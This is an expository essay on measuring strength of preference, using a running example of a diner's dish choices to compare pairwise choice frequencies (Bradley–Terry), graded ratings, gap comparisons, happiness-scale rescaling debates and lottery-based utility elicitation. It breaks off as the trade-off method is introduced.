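# Measuring strength of preference with ratings, response times and lotteries

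## What does it mean to say that one preference is stronger than another?

A preference is a comparison between two options. A person prefers tea to coffee if she ranks tea higher. Strength of preference, which some writers call preference intensity, is how much more she prefers one option to the other. She may prefer tea to coffee only slightly, but much prefer either to having nothing to drink. It is fairly easy to infer her ranking from her choices, but much harder to observe how strong her preferences are, and for a long time many economists thought it best to avoid the subject.

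The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces how this came about. Economists before the twentieth century largely agreed that people seek pleasure and that differences in the amount of pleasure explain their choices. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so social scientists should study only the order of a person's preferences. In 1934, John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and argued for removing measurable utility from economics altogether. But Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found ways to put numbers on the strength of preferences without appealing to pleasure. "Utility" now usually means a number that represents a person's preferences, with no claim about how much she enjoys anything.

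Suppose that Ana prefers dish A to dish B and dish B to dish C, and that she always takes the dish she prefers when offered two of them. An observer can describe her preferences by giving A a utility of 10, B a utility of 4 and C a utility of 0, because she takes the dish with the higher utility from every pair. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 fit the same choices equally well, but they differ from the first set on which preference is stronger. With 10, 4 and 0, the gap between A and B is 6 and the gap between B and C is 4, so Ana's preference for A over B is stronger. With 10, 9 and 0, the gaps are 1 and 9, so her preference for B over C is much stronger. Watching her make more choices between pairs of these dishes would not help the observer decide which description is right.

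The disagreement matters when Ana must weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. Suppose the canteen offers her either B for certain or a surprise dish that is A or C with equal chance. If she takes the surprise dish, she risks getting C instead of B for the chance of getting A instead of B. If she goes by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, the surprise dish is worth 5 to her under either description. She should then take it under the first description, where B is worth 4, but choose B under the second, where B is worth 9.

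### Ordinal and interval scales

An ordinal scale uses numbers to represent only the order of a person's preferences. On such a scale, u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y, and any change to the numbers that keeps their order gives an equally good scale. So (10, 4, 0) and (10, 9, 0) give the same description of Ana's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a theorem that, when the number of options is finite, such a scale exists if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that she can compare any two options, and transitive means that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

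The drawback is that averages of ordinal numbers mean nothing, which is also the problem Ana has with the surprise dish. The same entry gives an example with two pairs of prospects. The first pair has utilities 2 and 4, which average 3, and the second has 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four numbers in the same order but gives the second pair the higher average.

An interval scale carries more information. Its origin and unit are free, but the ratios between differences are not. Temperature is the familiar case. The step from 41 to 43 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 27 to 29, and it remains so in Fahrenheit, where both steps come to 3.6 degrees. By contrast, 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. (Length has a natural zero and does allow such statements, which makes it a ratio scale.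 Most attempts to measure preference have aimed only at an interval scale.)

The step from Celsius to Fahrenheit is a positive affine transformation. It replaces every value u by a·u + c, where a is greater than zero: a changes the unit and c moves the origin. Applied to Ana's first set of utilities with a = 3 and c = 7, it turns 10, 4 and 0 into 37, 19 and 7. The gaps grow from 6 and 4 to 18 and 12, and their ratio is 1.5 both times. This holds for any a and c, because c drops out when one value is subtracted from another and a drops out when one difference is divided by another:

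[(a·u(A) + c) − (a·u(B) + c)] / [(a·u(B) + c) − (a·u(C) + c)] = [u(A) − u(B)] / [u(B) − u(C)]

Other changes keep the order and spoil the ratio. Squaring is one of them.

| Utilities of A, B, C | How they relate to the first row | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Ratio of the gaps | Choice by expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 0 | | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | surprise dish (5 against 4) |
| 37, 19, 7 | 3u + 7 | 18 | 12 | 1.5 | surprise dish (22 against 19) |
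| 100, 16, 0 | u squared | 84 | 16 | 5.25 | surprise dish (50 against 16) |
| 10, 9, 0 | same order only | 1 | 9 | 0.11 | B (9 against 5) |

No values of a and c turn the first row into the last. Keeping A at 10 and C at 0 requires a = 1 and c = 0, which leaves B at 4.

With three options, an interval scale adds one number to the ranking. Arbital's *Utility function* gives the example of a person for whom having no ice cream has a utility of 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8. Apart from the order, these figures express only that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla. Doubling the figures or adding 5 to each would not change what the person would do.

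Fixing a scale for Ana means determining everything about her utilities except the origin and the unit. For her three dishes, that means the ranking and one ratio of gaps, and each further dish adds one more ratio. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity when the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. In this sense, data identify Ana's scale if, together with the assumptions, they determine the ranking and every ratio. Her unit would still be arbitrary, so it need not match the unit on anyone else's scale.

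### What repeated choices can show

A scale needs a procedure for finding the numbers. The simplest would be to keep watching Ana choose. This is more promising than the example so far suggests, because real people are not perfectly consistent. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites extensive evidence that people who face the same options repeatedly often choose differently. The closer two options are in value, the more evenly people's choices divide between them. In a 1951 experiment on bets, Mosteller and Nogee estimated their subjects' utilities and found that subjects did not always choose the option with the higher utility, but chose it more often when the difference was larger. How often Ana picks one dish over another is therefore a clue to how much she prefers it.

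The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, makes the clue exact. Under this model the probability that a person chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the utility difference, an S-shaped curve. It stands at one half when the two utilities are equal and approaches 1 as u(x) pulls ahead. Solving for the difference gives

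u(x) − u(y) = ln [P / (1 − P)]

so that the gap in utility is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose that over many lunches Ana picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. The gap between A and B is then ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and the gap between B and C is ln 9, or about 2.20. Her preference for B over C is about 5.4 times as strong as her preference for A over B. The observer can also run a check. The two gaps add up to 2.60, which means that Ana should pick A over C about 93% of the time.

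Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding a constant to every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because only differences enter the formula. The noise sets the unit, so a gap of 1 means that Ana takes the better dish about 73% of the time. Lambert's book is about training language models on human judgements, where this model of choice is the usual starting point. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a program that scores each answer, so that the differences in score fit the choices under the formula.

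All this depends on an assumption about noise. We can think of Ana's choice at each lunch as a comparison of two momentary values, each the sum of a stable utility and a random disturbance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry formula follows from this kind of model if the difference between the momentary values has a logistic distribution centred on the difference between the stable utilities. If the distribution is instead normal, the familiar bell curve, the same 60% and 90% yield a ratio of 5.1 rather than 5.4. Ana should then pick A over C 94% of the time instead of 93%, a difference that would take several thousand lunches to detect. The two versions differ more when preferences are stronger. If she had picked B over C 99.9% of the time, the ratio would be 17 with logistic noise and 12 with normal noise.

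Lopsided noise is a worse problem, because it can reverse the ranking that an observer infers. Suppose that B's utility is higher than A's by 1. On 60% of days a disturbance shifts the comparison by 2 in favour of A, and on the other 40% it shifts the comparison by 3 in favour of B. The disturbances average zero, but on 60% of days A comes out ahead by 1 and Ana picks it, even though she prefers B. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that she prefers A, and could not check that assumption by looking at the noise directly, because utility is hidden. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that "nothing can be learned about preferences without making distributional assumptions", and add that with suitable assumptions one can "learn" anything. They cite Buschena and Zilberman, who showed in 2000 that a single set of data favoured rivals of expected utility theory if the noise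 had the same spread in every choice, but that the rivals lost their advantage once the spread could vary.

Even if the logistic form is correct, the method becomes imprecise when one option almost always wins. In 100 choices between two dishes, an increase from 50 to 51 wins for the first dish raises its estimated advantage by 0.04, while an increase from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70. At 100 wins the formula gives an infinite gap, and the observer knows only that the preference is strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that nearly certain choices give minimal insight into the degree of preference. This is a problem because the size of a preference often matters most when the preference is strong.

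The imprecision also affects predictions about other pairs. Suppose that Ana picks A over C 99% of the time and B over C 99% of the time, and has never had to choose between A and B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A and B have equal utility, so the model predicts that she will choose each half the time. If the true figure for A over C is 99.9%, the model predicts that she will pick A over B 91% of the time. An error of less than one percentage point for one pair has produced an error of 41 points for another. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) proves that this sensitivity has no upper limit. For any factor, there are probabilities close to 0 or 1 at which a small change for one pair produces a change more than that many times as large for another. Models of how people rank three or more options at once are less sensitive but still have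 the problem.

Researchers have therefore turned to data that might reflect strength more directly. With graded ratings, Ana scores each dish, say from 0 to 10, or marks how much better she finds one than the other. With lotteries, the observer offers her a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields either A or C, and varies the stated chance of A until she is indifferent between the two. The observer can also record how long she takes to choose, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add the most information when the preference is strong, and little when it is weak.

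## What do graded ratings fix?

The most direct way to learn how strong Ana's preferences are is to ask her. She can rate each dish, and an observer can then subtract one rating from another, or she can rate the gap between two dishes directly. People who judge the answers of AI models also use both formats. Ratings of gaps can yield a scale under much weaker assumptions than ratings of single dishes.

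Suppose that Ana rates A, B and C at 9, 5 and 2. The gaps are 4 and 3, so her preference for A over B looks 1.33 times as strong as her preference for B over C. That ratio is correct if her reporting function, the rule by which she turns what she feels into a number, is linear, so that every point on the scale stands for the same amount of value to her. But she might report the square of what she feels. The true values are then the square roots of her ratings, with gaps of about 0.76 and 0.82, so her preference for B over C is the stronger one.

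| Ana's true values are | A, B, C | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Ratio of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her ratings | 9, 5, 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| the square roots of her ratings | 3, 2.24, 1.41 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| the squares of her ratings | 81, 25, 4 | 56 | 21 | 2.67 |

If the observer knows only that Ana gives higher ratings to dishes she values more, the true value of B could lie anywhere between the values of C and A. The ratio of the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C could then be any positive number, so her ratings give only an ordinal scale. If the observer knows her reporting function exactly, the same three ratings give an interval scale.

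Ratings of more dishes would not reveal the function, because the differences between her ratings add up whatever rule she uses. If she rates A 4 points above B and B 3 points above C, then A is 7 points above C. Ratings of the gaps themselves can fail to add up, so they allow a check. Suppose she rates A's advantage over B at 4, B's advantage over C at 3, and A's advantage over C at only 6. Her gap ratings then cannot be proportional to the gaps, but they may still be in the right order. If she always gives a larger gap a higher rating, the observer learns that she prefers A to B more strongly than B to C. This is enough to distinguish utilities of 10, 4 and 0 from utilities of 10, 9 and 0, which no choice between two dishes could do.

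### Building a scale from comparisons of gaps

With enough options, the order of the gaps is all that an interval scale requires. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, proved this for a person who makes two kinds of judgement: which of two options she prefers, and which of two gaps is larger. The size of a gap ignores direction, so the gap from A to B is the same as the gap from B to A. The theory that follows from such judgements is known as difference measurement. Suppes and Winet use eleven axioms, some of which are bookkeeping. Besides a complete and transitive ranking of the options, the main ones are these:

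- Ana can compare any two gaps, and her comparisons are transitive.
- If B lies between A and C in her ranking, the gap A–B is smaller than the gap A–C.
- Adjacent gaps add. Suppose that B lies between A and C, and that E lies between D and F. If the gap A–B is no larger than D–E, and B–C is no larger than E–F, then A–C is no larger than D–F.
- Any two options have a midpoint, a third option whose gaps to both are equal.
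- If one gap is smaller than another, some option inside the larger gap marks off a part at least as large as the smaller one.
- No gap is infinitely small compared with another. However small a gap is, as long as Ana is not indifferent between its two ends, equal steps no larger than that gap can divide any larger gap, and a finite number of them is enough. This is called the Archimedean axiom.

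These can produce numbers if a canteen has a very long menu. The observer finds a dish halfway between C and A, so that Ana considers the gap below it as large as the gap above it, then finds the midpoint of each half, and so on. Five rounds of halving give 32 equal steps from C to A. If Ana prefers B to the dish at step 12 but prefers the dish at step 13 to B, the gap B–C is between 12 and 13 steps and the gap A–B is between 19 and 20, so the ratio of A–B to B–C is between 1.46 and 1.67. Ten rounds give 1,024 steps. If B falls between steps 409 and 410, the ratio is between 1.498 and 1.504.

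The observer can measure a gap by counting equal steps because adjacent gaps add, so ten steps laid end to end match any other ten steps of the same size. The Archimedean axiom guarantees that the observer can find steps small enough to measure any gap and will need only finitely many. Ana never gives a number; she only says which dish she prefers and which gap is larger.

Suppes and Winet's theorem states that if the axioms hold, there is a function u for which both of the following are true:

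x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y)

the gap x–y is no larger than the gap z–w exactly when |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ |u(z) − u(w)|

Any other function that satisfies both conditions is a positive affine transformation of u, because a scale that fits Ana's comparisons must give each of the equal steps the same difference in value. Once the observer has chosen a number for C and a higher number for A, these determine all the other values. The two choices set only the origin and the unit. This is an example of what Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call representational measurement, in which observations can be recoded in familiar mathematical structures in a reasonably unique way.

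The theorem assumes that Ana can compare gaps, but many economists doubted that such comparisons meant anything unless they showed up in choices. According to Baccelli and Mongin (2016), Suppes broke with the view that only order matters by letting utility represent differences in preference, but he still tied utility to choice. Suppes and Winet suggest several ways to connect comparisons of gaps to choices. In one, a woman who has no toaster, floor waxer, waffle iron or blender is given the first two. She may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. She should choose the waffle iron if she prefers it to the toaster at least as much as she prefers the blender to the waxer.

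Ana could do the same with lunches. Suppose she has vouchers for B on Monday and C on Tuesday, and may upgrade either Monday's to A, which gives her A and C, or Tuesday's to B, which gives her B twice. If her utilities for A, B and C are 10, 4 and 0, she should upgrade Monday, for a total of 10 rather than 8. If they are 10, 9 and 0, she should upgrade Tuesday, for a total of 18 rather than 10. This assumes that the value of one lunch does not depend on the other. If she dislikes eating the same dish two days running, she may upgrade Monday even though the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B. Suppes and Winet recognise this assumption and point out that an experiment with such trades could test it.

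Suppes and Winet also consider asking how much a person would pay for each upgrade. This works as long as she pays more for a larger gap, even if she does not value money at a constant rate. Lotteries are another option, but they bring in her attitude to risk. For some purposes Suppes and Winet see no need for choices, and they think that welfare economists in particular have good grounds for relying on introspection. They note that psychologists had long asked people to pick a tone midway between two others, which suggests that people can find midpoints. It is unclear whether people can do this as well for lunches, since dishes do not vary along one smooth dimension as tones do.

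### What a five-point scale lacks

Suppose Ana rates 33 dishes from 1 to 5. When she gives one dish a 4 and another a 3, she ranks them without comparing the gap between them to the gap between a 3 and a 2. The equal spacing comes from the numbers printed on the form, not from any judgement she made.

Five categories are also too few. At least seven of the 33 dishes must share a rating, and she may have clear preferences among those seven. She has no number for a dish halfway between a typical 3 and a typical 4, so the observer cannot find the midpoints that the construction needs. If she has rated one dish 5, she can only give another 5 to a dish she finds far better.

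Asking Ana to grade each gap on a five-step scale, from "about the same" to "very much better", deals with the missing comparisons but leaves the scale coarse. Two gaps that she grades "slightly better" may differ a good deal in size. Finer grades can't make up for a short menu either. With only three dishes, Ana can say at most that the gap A–B is larger than the gap B–C. This places B somewhere in the lower half of the range from C to A, and no further comparison among those dishes narrows it down. Even six appliances are too few to satisfy Suppes and Winet's axioms, although they expect a larger set to come closer. The number of judgements rises quickly as the set grows. Rating the gap in every pair of 33 dishes takes 528 judgements.

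### When rescaling reverses an average

Most surveys collect single ratings from many people rather than judgments about gaps, and researchers compare the averages. A non-linear reporting function can change which group has the higher average. Suppose that half the customers of one canteen rate it 9 and the other half rate it 2, while every customer of a second canteen rates it 5. The first canteen has the higher average rating, 5.5 against 5. But if the true values are the square roots of the ratings, the second canteen has the higher average value, 2.24 against 2.21. As with Ana's three dishes, the first canteen has the higher average value only if the step from 5 to 9 is worth more than the step from 2 to 5.

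In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argued that this threatens almost everything researchers have concluded from average happiness. A typical question offers three answers: very happy, pretty happy and not too happy. Each answer covers a range of possible feelings, and researchers do not see where in the range a person falls. Without further assumptions, they can conclude that group 1 is happier on average than group 2 only if three extreme conditions hold. Nobody in group 1 can choose the lowest answer, because even a few such people could be miserable enough to pull down the average. For the opposite reason, nobody in group 2 can choose the highest. The share of group 1 choosing the highest answer must also be at least as large as the share of group 2 choosing the middle one. In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) found that none of nine well-known findings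 met these conditions.

Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness has a normal distribution in each group. The ranking of the averages then survives any rescaling if the two groups have exactly the same spread. If they do not, an exponential rescaling can reverse it. Let h be happiness on the scale where it is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and replace h by e^(ch), where c is positive. The new average is

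exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

which rises with the spread as well as with the mean. The two groups are level when

c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²)

Suppose that group 1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while group 2 has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2. Group 1 is happier on the original scale, but group 2 moves ahead once c exceeds 0.91. The exponential stretches the top of the scale, where the more varied group has more people. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, a rescaling that stretches the bottom does the same job. Bond and Lang reversed all nine findings with rescalings of these two kinds, and they consider the rescalings plausible. (They also rejected the assumption that different groups use the scale in the same way, which is a separate difficulty for comparisons between people.)

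Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, replied that such reversals are harder to achieve than this suggests. Giving the answers new numbers can reverse a result only if the factor under study moves people up in one part of the scale and down in another. The two canteens meet this condition because the first has more very high ratings and more very low ones. If the first canteen's ratings had instead been half 9s and half 5s, and the second's half 5s and half 2s, the first would have the higher average under every rescaling that keeps the ratings in the same order.

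One of the nine findings, the Easterlin paradox, shows how the test works. The paradox is that people in a country do not become happier on average as the country grows richer. In American data from 1973 to 2006, a 10% rise in income per head went with a fall of about half a percentage point in the share of people who were very happy and about a quarter of a point in the share who were not too happy. With the answers coded 1, 2 and 3, average happiness falls slightly as income rises. It rises instead if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". That does not seem outlandish, and Kaiser and Vendrik allow that it may be plausible. But even when they set the upper step to zero, the rise was not statistically significant.

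Bond and Lang did find a significant reversal in these data, because their method also lets happiness vary with income among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call this speculative, since a three-answer survey contains no evidence about such variation. Later evidence favours Kaiser and Vendrik on this point. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked people for a rating and then for their exact position within it, and the finer answers gave almost the same results as the coarse ones. In further datasets, only 2 of 42 estimates differed enough to cause concern. This test assumes that people use the finer scale linearly, so it does not show how unevenly they space the numbers themselves.

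### How evenly people space the numbers

Kaiser and Lepinteur tried to measure that spacing. They take the gaps in value between neighbouring points on the scale, express each as a share of the whole range, and calculate

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest standard deviation they could have)

If all the gaps are equal, C is 0 and the reporting function is linear. If a single gap takes up the whole range, C is 1. A scale from 0 to 10 has ten gaps, and the denominator is 0.3.

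In the 2025 version of their study, they surveyed 1,268 people in the United Kingdom and estimated C by four methods.

| Method | What respondents did | Estimate of C | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prompt | Rated their satisfaction with life; a random half received an instruction to treat the points as equally spaced | 0.105 | 0.078–0.153 |
| Height | Rated how tall they were from 0 to 10, then gave their height in feet and inches | 0.111 | 0.102–0.178 |
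| Weight | Rated how heavy they were from 0 to 10, then gave their weight | 0.151 | 0.115–0.229 |
| Sliders | Moved markers on a line to show how far apart they took the points to be | 0.105 | 0.095–0.115 |

The prompt works only if people follow it. The height and weight questions are informative about satisfaction only if people use the numbers the same way when they rate satisfaction. The sliders work only if people know how they use a scale. The low figures from all these methods are still some evidence, because the methods are so different. However, the methods disagreed about where the larger gaps are. With the linear prompt, the points from 0 to 4 seemed to cover a somewhat wider range than the rest, while with the height question the points from 8 to 10 did. Researchers therefore have no agreed curve for correcting the ratings.

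The slider estimate also depended on the study's design. In a revised version, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) started the markers at random positions to avoid nudging people towards equal spacing. They surveyed 1,127 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Their preferred estimate of C, based on the 883 who passed the attention and comprehension checks, rose to 0.174. About 36% of respondents said they meant the spacing to be equal, roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and very few had a C above 0.5. Age, income and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the variation.

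Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran the analyses in more than 70 published articles, which gave them over 28,000 estimates of how different factors relate to wellbeing. They asked which estimates would change sign if people spaced the numbers differently. In 2025 they treated values of C up to 0.15 as plausible and could reverse about 20% of the estimates within that limit. With the higher figures from the new survey, the share is about 25%. If any increasing reporting function is allowed, it is about 60% in both versions. Most of these estimates are for background variables, and the original articles never printed them. Plausible rescaling reversed a smaller share of the results that the articles discussed, and almost none of those that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Bond and Lang are therefore right that a purely ordinal reading leaves most signs undetermined, but most of the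 reversals require less even spacing than people report.

The relative size of two effects is much less certain. In American data on 1.2 million people, unemployment lowers life satisfaction and income raises it, and no increasing rescaling changes either sign. Researchers often divide one effect by the other to find how much extra income would make up for being unemployed. With equal spacing, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year. If C can be as high as 0.2, that figure ranges from $186,000 to $312,000. Across nine published studies, the average ratio of the two effects ranged from about 2 to about 5 under plausible rescaling.

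Researchers can avoid some of this problem by comparing medians, because rescaling the ratings without changing their order never changes which person is in the middle. Medians can show which group is higher, but the gap between them depends on the spacing of the ratings, just as the gap between averages does.

### From satisfaction to preference

These figures come mainly from questions about satisfaction with life, in which people rate a single state rather than compare two options. The same problem arises with any rating, because a rating depends on the reporting function as well as the underlying value. Among estimates in leading economics journals, Kaiser and Lepinteur could reverse 44% of those based on scales of political preferences, 56% of those based on scales of risk aversion and 41% of those based on scales of wellbeing, if they allowed any increasing rescaling. It is less certain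 that the typical value of C also applies to other ratings, since people may space the numbers differently when they rate dishes. Ratings may also measure the wrong thing. If Ana rates how much she enjoys a dish but chooses partly for her health, even perfectly linear ratings will not give the strength of her preferences.

Strength of preference also depends on ratios of gaps, which are the fragile part of the satisfaction results, and one person's quirks can't average out as a crowd's might. On a scale from 0 to 10, the square-root rule that reversed the order of Ana's two gaps has a C of 0.25. A C of only 0.04 can be enough to make the gaps A–B and B–C equal, which happens if each point between 5 and 9 is worth three quarters as much to her as each point between 2 and 5. If her C is 0.174, the average in the newer survey, and the observer doesn't know which parts of the scale she stretches,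 the ratio of the gaps could be anywhere from 0.32 to 9.

Her ratings are better evidence of which gap is larger when they are less evenly spaced. Had she rated the dishes 9, 3 and 2, the two gaps could be equal only if C were at least 0.25 and she stretched the step from 2 to 3 and squeezed the steps from 3 to 9. Those ratings would be fairly good evidence that she prefers A to B more strongly than B to C, but poor evidence that the first preference is six times as strong.

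## What do choices between lotteries fix?

Ana's ratings depend on how she uses the numbers on a form, and comparing gaps requires a long menu. Lotteries avoid both problems. A lottery is an option that yields specified outcomes with stated probabilities, like the canteen's surprise dish. Ana only has to say which of two options she would take. Because the observer can vary the chance of each dish as finely as needed, three dishes are enough to measure a ratio of gaps. But the observer has to assume something about how Ana deals with chance.

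### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that four assumptions about a person's choices are enough for an interval scale. Write L ≽ M if Ana finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, and L ~ M if she is indifferent. The expression pL + (1 − p)M stands for a lottery that gives her L with probability p and M otherwise. A dish she gets for certain also counts as a lottery. The first two assumptions are completeness and transitivity, now for her ranking of lotteries as well as dishes. The other two are these:

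- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p for which pL + (1 − p)N ~ M. In other words, some mixture of the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: for any N and any p above zero, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers.

Continuity would fail if dish C could kill Ana and she refused any chance of C, however small, to get A instead of B. Independence implies that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C. The rationale is that if C comes up, she gets the same dish whichever lottery she took. Most rival theories of choice under risk drop or weaken independence.

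If Ana's choices satisfy the axioms, then by the theorem there is a function u for which L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least as high as that of M. The proof constructs u by comparing each dish with lotteries between the best dish, A, and the worst, C. Continuity implies that every other dish is exactly as good to Ana as a lottery with some chance of A and C otherwise. Independence implies that she prefers a higher chance of A, so only one chance matches each dish, and the observer can use it as the dish's utility. If B is as good as a 40% chance of A, and a fourth dish, D, is as good as a 70% chance, their utilities are 0.4 and 0.7.

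A lottery might give Ana B or D with equal chance. By independence, she does not mind if the observer replaces each dish with the gamble she finds equally good. Her overall chance of A is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, which is also the lottery's expected utility. Every lottery over dishes reduces in this way to a single chance of A, and she prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

Any other function v whose expected values fit her choices must also make B as good as a 40% chance of A:

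v(B) = 0.4·v(A) + 0.6·v(C) = [v(A) − v(C)]·0.4 + v(C)

The same equation holds for every dish, with that dish's utility in place of 0.4. So v = a·u + c, where a = v(A) − v(C) and c = v(C), which makes v a positive affine transformation of u. Economists call such a function a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Ana's choices fix the ratios of the gaps between her utilities, but whether those ratios measure strength of preference or partly reflect her attitude to risk is a separate question. The values 1 and 0 for A and C are only a convention, so adding her utilities to another customer's would not yet be meaningful.

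### The standard gamble

The usual way to measure such utilities follows the proof. In the standard gamble, also called the probability-equivalent method, the observer sets u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Ana then chooses between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The observer varies p until she is indifferent, at which point

u(B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C) = p

If she is indifferent at p = 0.4, then u(B) = 0.4. The gap between A and B is 0.6 and the gap between B and C is 0.4, so the first is 1.5 times the second. Utilities of 10, 4 and 0 give the same ratio. If her utilities were 10, 9 and 0, she would be indifferent only at p = 0.9.

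The observer can find the probability by bisection, without asking Ana to name it. With p at 0.5 she takes the gamble, so u(B) is below 0.5. At 0.25 she takes B, so u(B) is above 0.25. At 0.375 she takes B again, and at 0.4375 she takes the gamble. Each choice halves the remaining range. After seven choices, u(B) lies between 0.398 and 0.406, and the ratio of the gaps lies between 1.46 and 1.51. After ten, the ratio lies between 1.498 and 1.504. With only comparisons of gaps, the observer needed 1,024 equal steps to reach that precision.

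This assumes that Ana never makes a mistake. If she takes B by mistake at 0.5, the search stays above 0.5 and never reaches the right answer. Mistakes are most likely in the last few choices, when she finds the two options almost equally good. A careful observer therefore repeats questions or restarts the search from a different probability.

Another lottery can test whether her answers are consistent, a check that ratings of single dishes don't allow. If B is as good as a 40% chance of A, with C otherwise, then by independence a 50% chance of B should be as good as a 20% chance of A, again with C otherwise. If D has a utility of 0.7, it should be as good as an even chance of A or B, because 0.7 is halfway between 1 and 0.4.

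### When people distort probabilities

The standard gamble takes a 40% chance of A at face value, and people often do not. Rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory are two theories that allow for this. When both outcomes are gains, each replaces the probability p of the better outcome with a weight w(p), so that the gamble is worth

w(p)·u(A) + (1 − w(p))·u(C)

Ana is then indifferent when w(p) = u(B), so an observer who takes p as her utility for B is right only if w(p) = p. The weighting doesn't affect the sure dish, because w(1) = 1. If she underweights high probabilities, she will favour sure things over risky ones more than expected utility allows, which psychologists call the certainty effect.

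Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers to find the typical shape of these weights. Their baseline formula is

w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

where γ measures how sensitive a person is to changes in probability and δ raises or lowers the whole curve. If both are 1, the person takes probabilities at face value. The averages were 0.68 for γ and 0.98 for δ. With these values a 10% chance counts as about 18% and a 90% chance as about 81%. If Ana had this average curve, the standard gamble would give the following results.

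| True utility of B | True ratio of A–B to B–C | Chance of A at which she is indifferent | Ratio the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.12 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The error is small when B is near the middle of the range and large when it is near either end. In the last row, Ana's preference for B over C is 9 times as strong as her preference for A over B, but the observer would conclude that it is 26 times as strong.

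Ana may also be far from average. Imai and colleagues expect future studies to find values of δ both well above and well below 1. Suppose she is a pessimist with a δ of two thirds and a γ of 0.68. A 50% chance then has a weight of 0.4, so she is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C. The observer concludes that u(B) is 0.5 and that the two gaps are equal, but the first is 1.5 times the second.

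The consistency check would reveal the problem. An observer who believes that u(B) is 0.5 expects her to find a 50% chance of B as good as a 25% chance of A. But she prefers the chance of A, which is worth 0.24 to her, to the chance of B, which is worth 0.16. She becomes indifferent only when the chance of A falls to about 14%, and the observer would then calculate that u(B) is 0.27. The two sets of questions therefore give estimates of 0.5 and 0.27, while the true value is 0.4.

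One remedy is to correct the answers with a typical weighting curve. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) did this with estimates of probability weighting and loss aversion from prospect theory. They compared the standard gamble with the certainty-equivalent method, in which the observer fixes the gamble and varies the sure outcome. The two methods gave different utilities, and the correction removed the discrepancy in their experiment.

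That helps with averages over many people, but it may not help with one person. The average curve from the meta-analysis would change the pessimistic Ana's 0.5 only to 0.49, leaving nearly all of the error. It is also hard to predict who needs which curve. Imai and colleagues recorded many features of each study, such as the country, the type of participant and the way of asking, but these explained only about a fifth of the variation in γ and δ between studies. The way of asking was the best predictor. For example, participants were more sensitive to probability in studies that used lists of choices in which the probability varies than in studies that used lists in which a sure amount varies. Other differences between the studies might explain this, but it could also mean that Ana's own curve would change with the way she is asked.

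### The trade-off method

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) introduced a way to measure utility without knowing the weights. The method needs outcomes that can vary in small steps, such as money. Suppose Ana finds dish C exactly as good as $4 of canteen credit, B as good as $7 and A as good as $15. The observer picks an event whose probability nobody has to know, such as rain tomorrow, and proceeds as follows.

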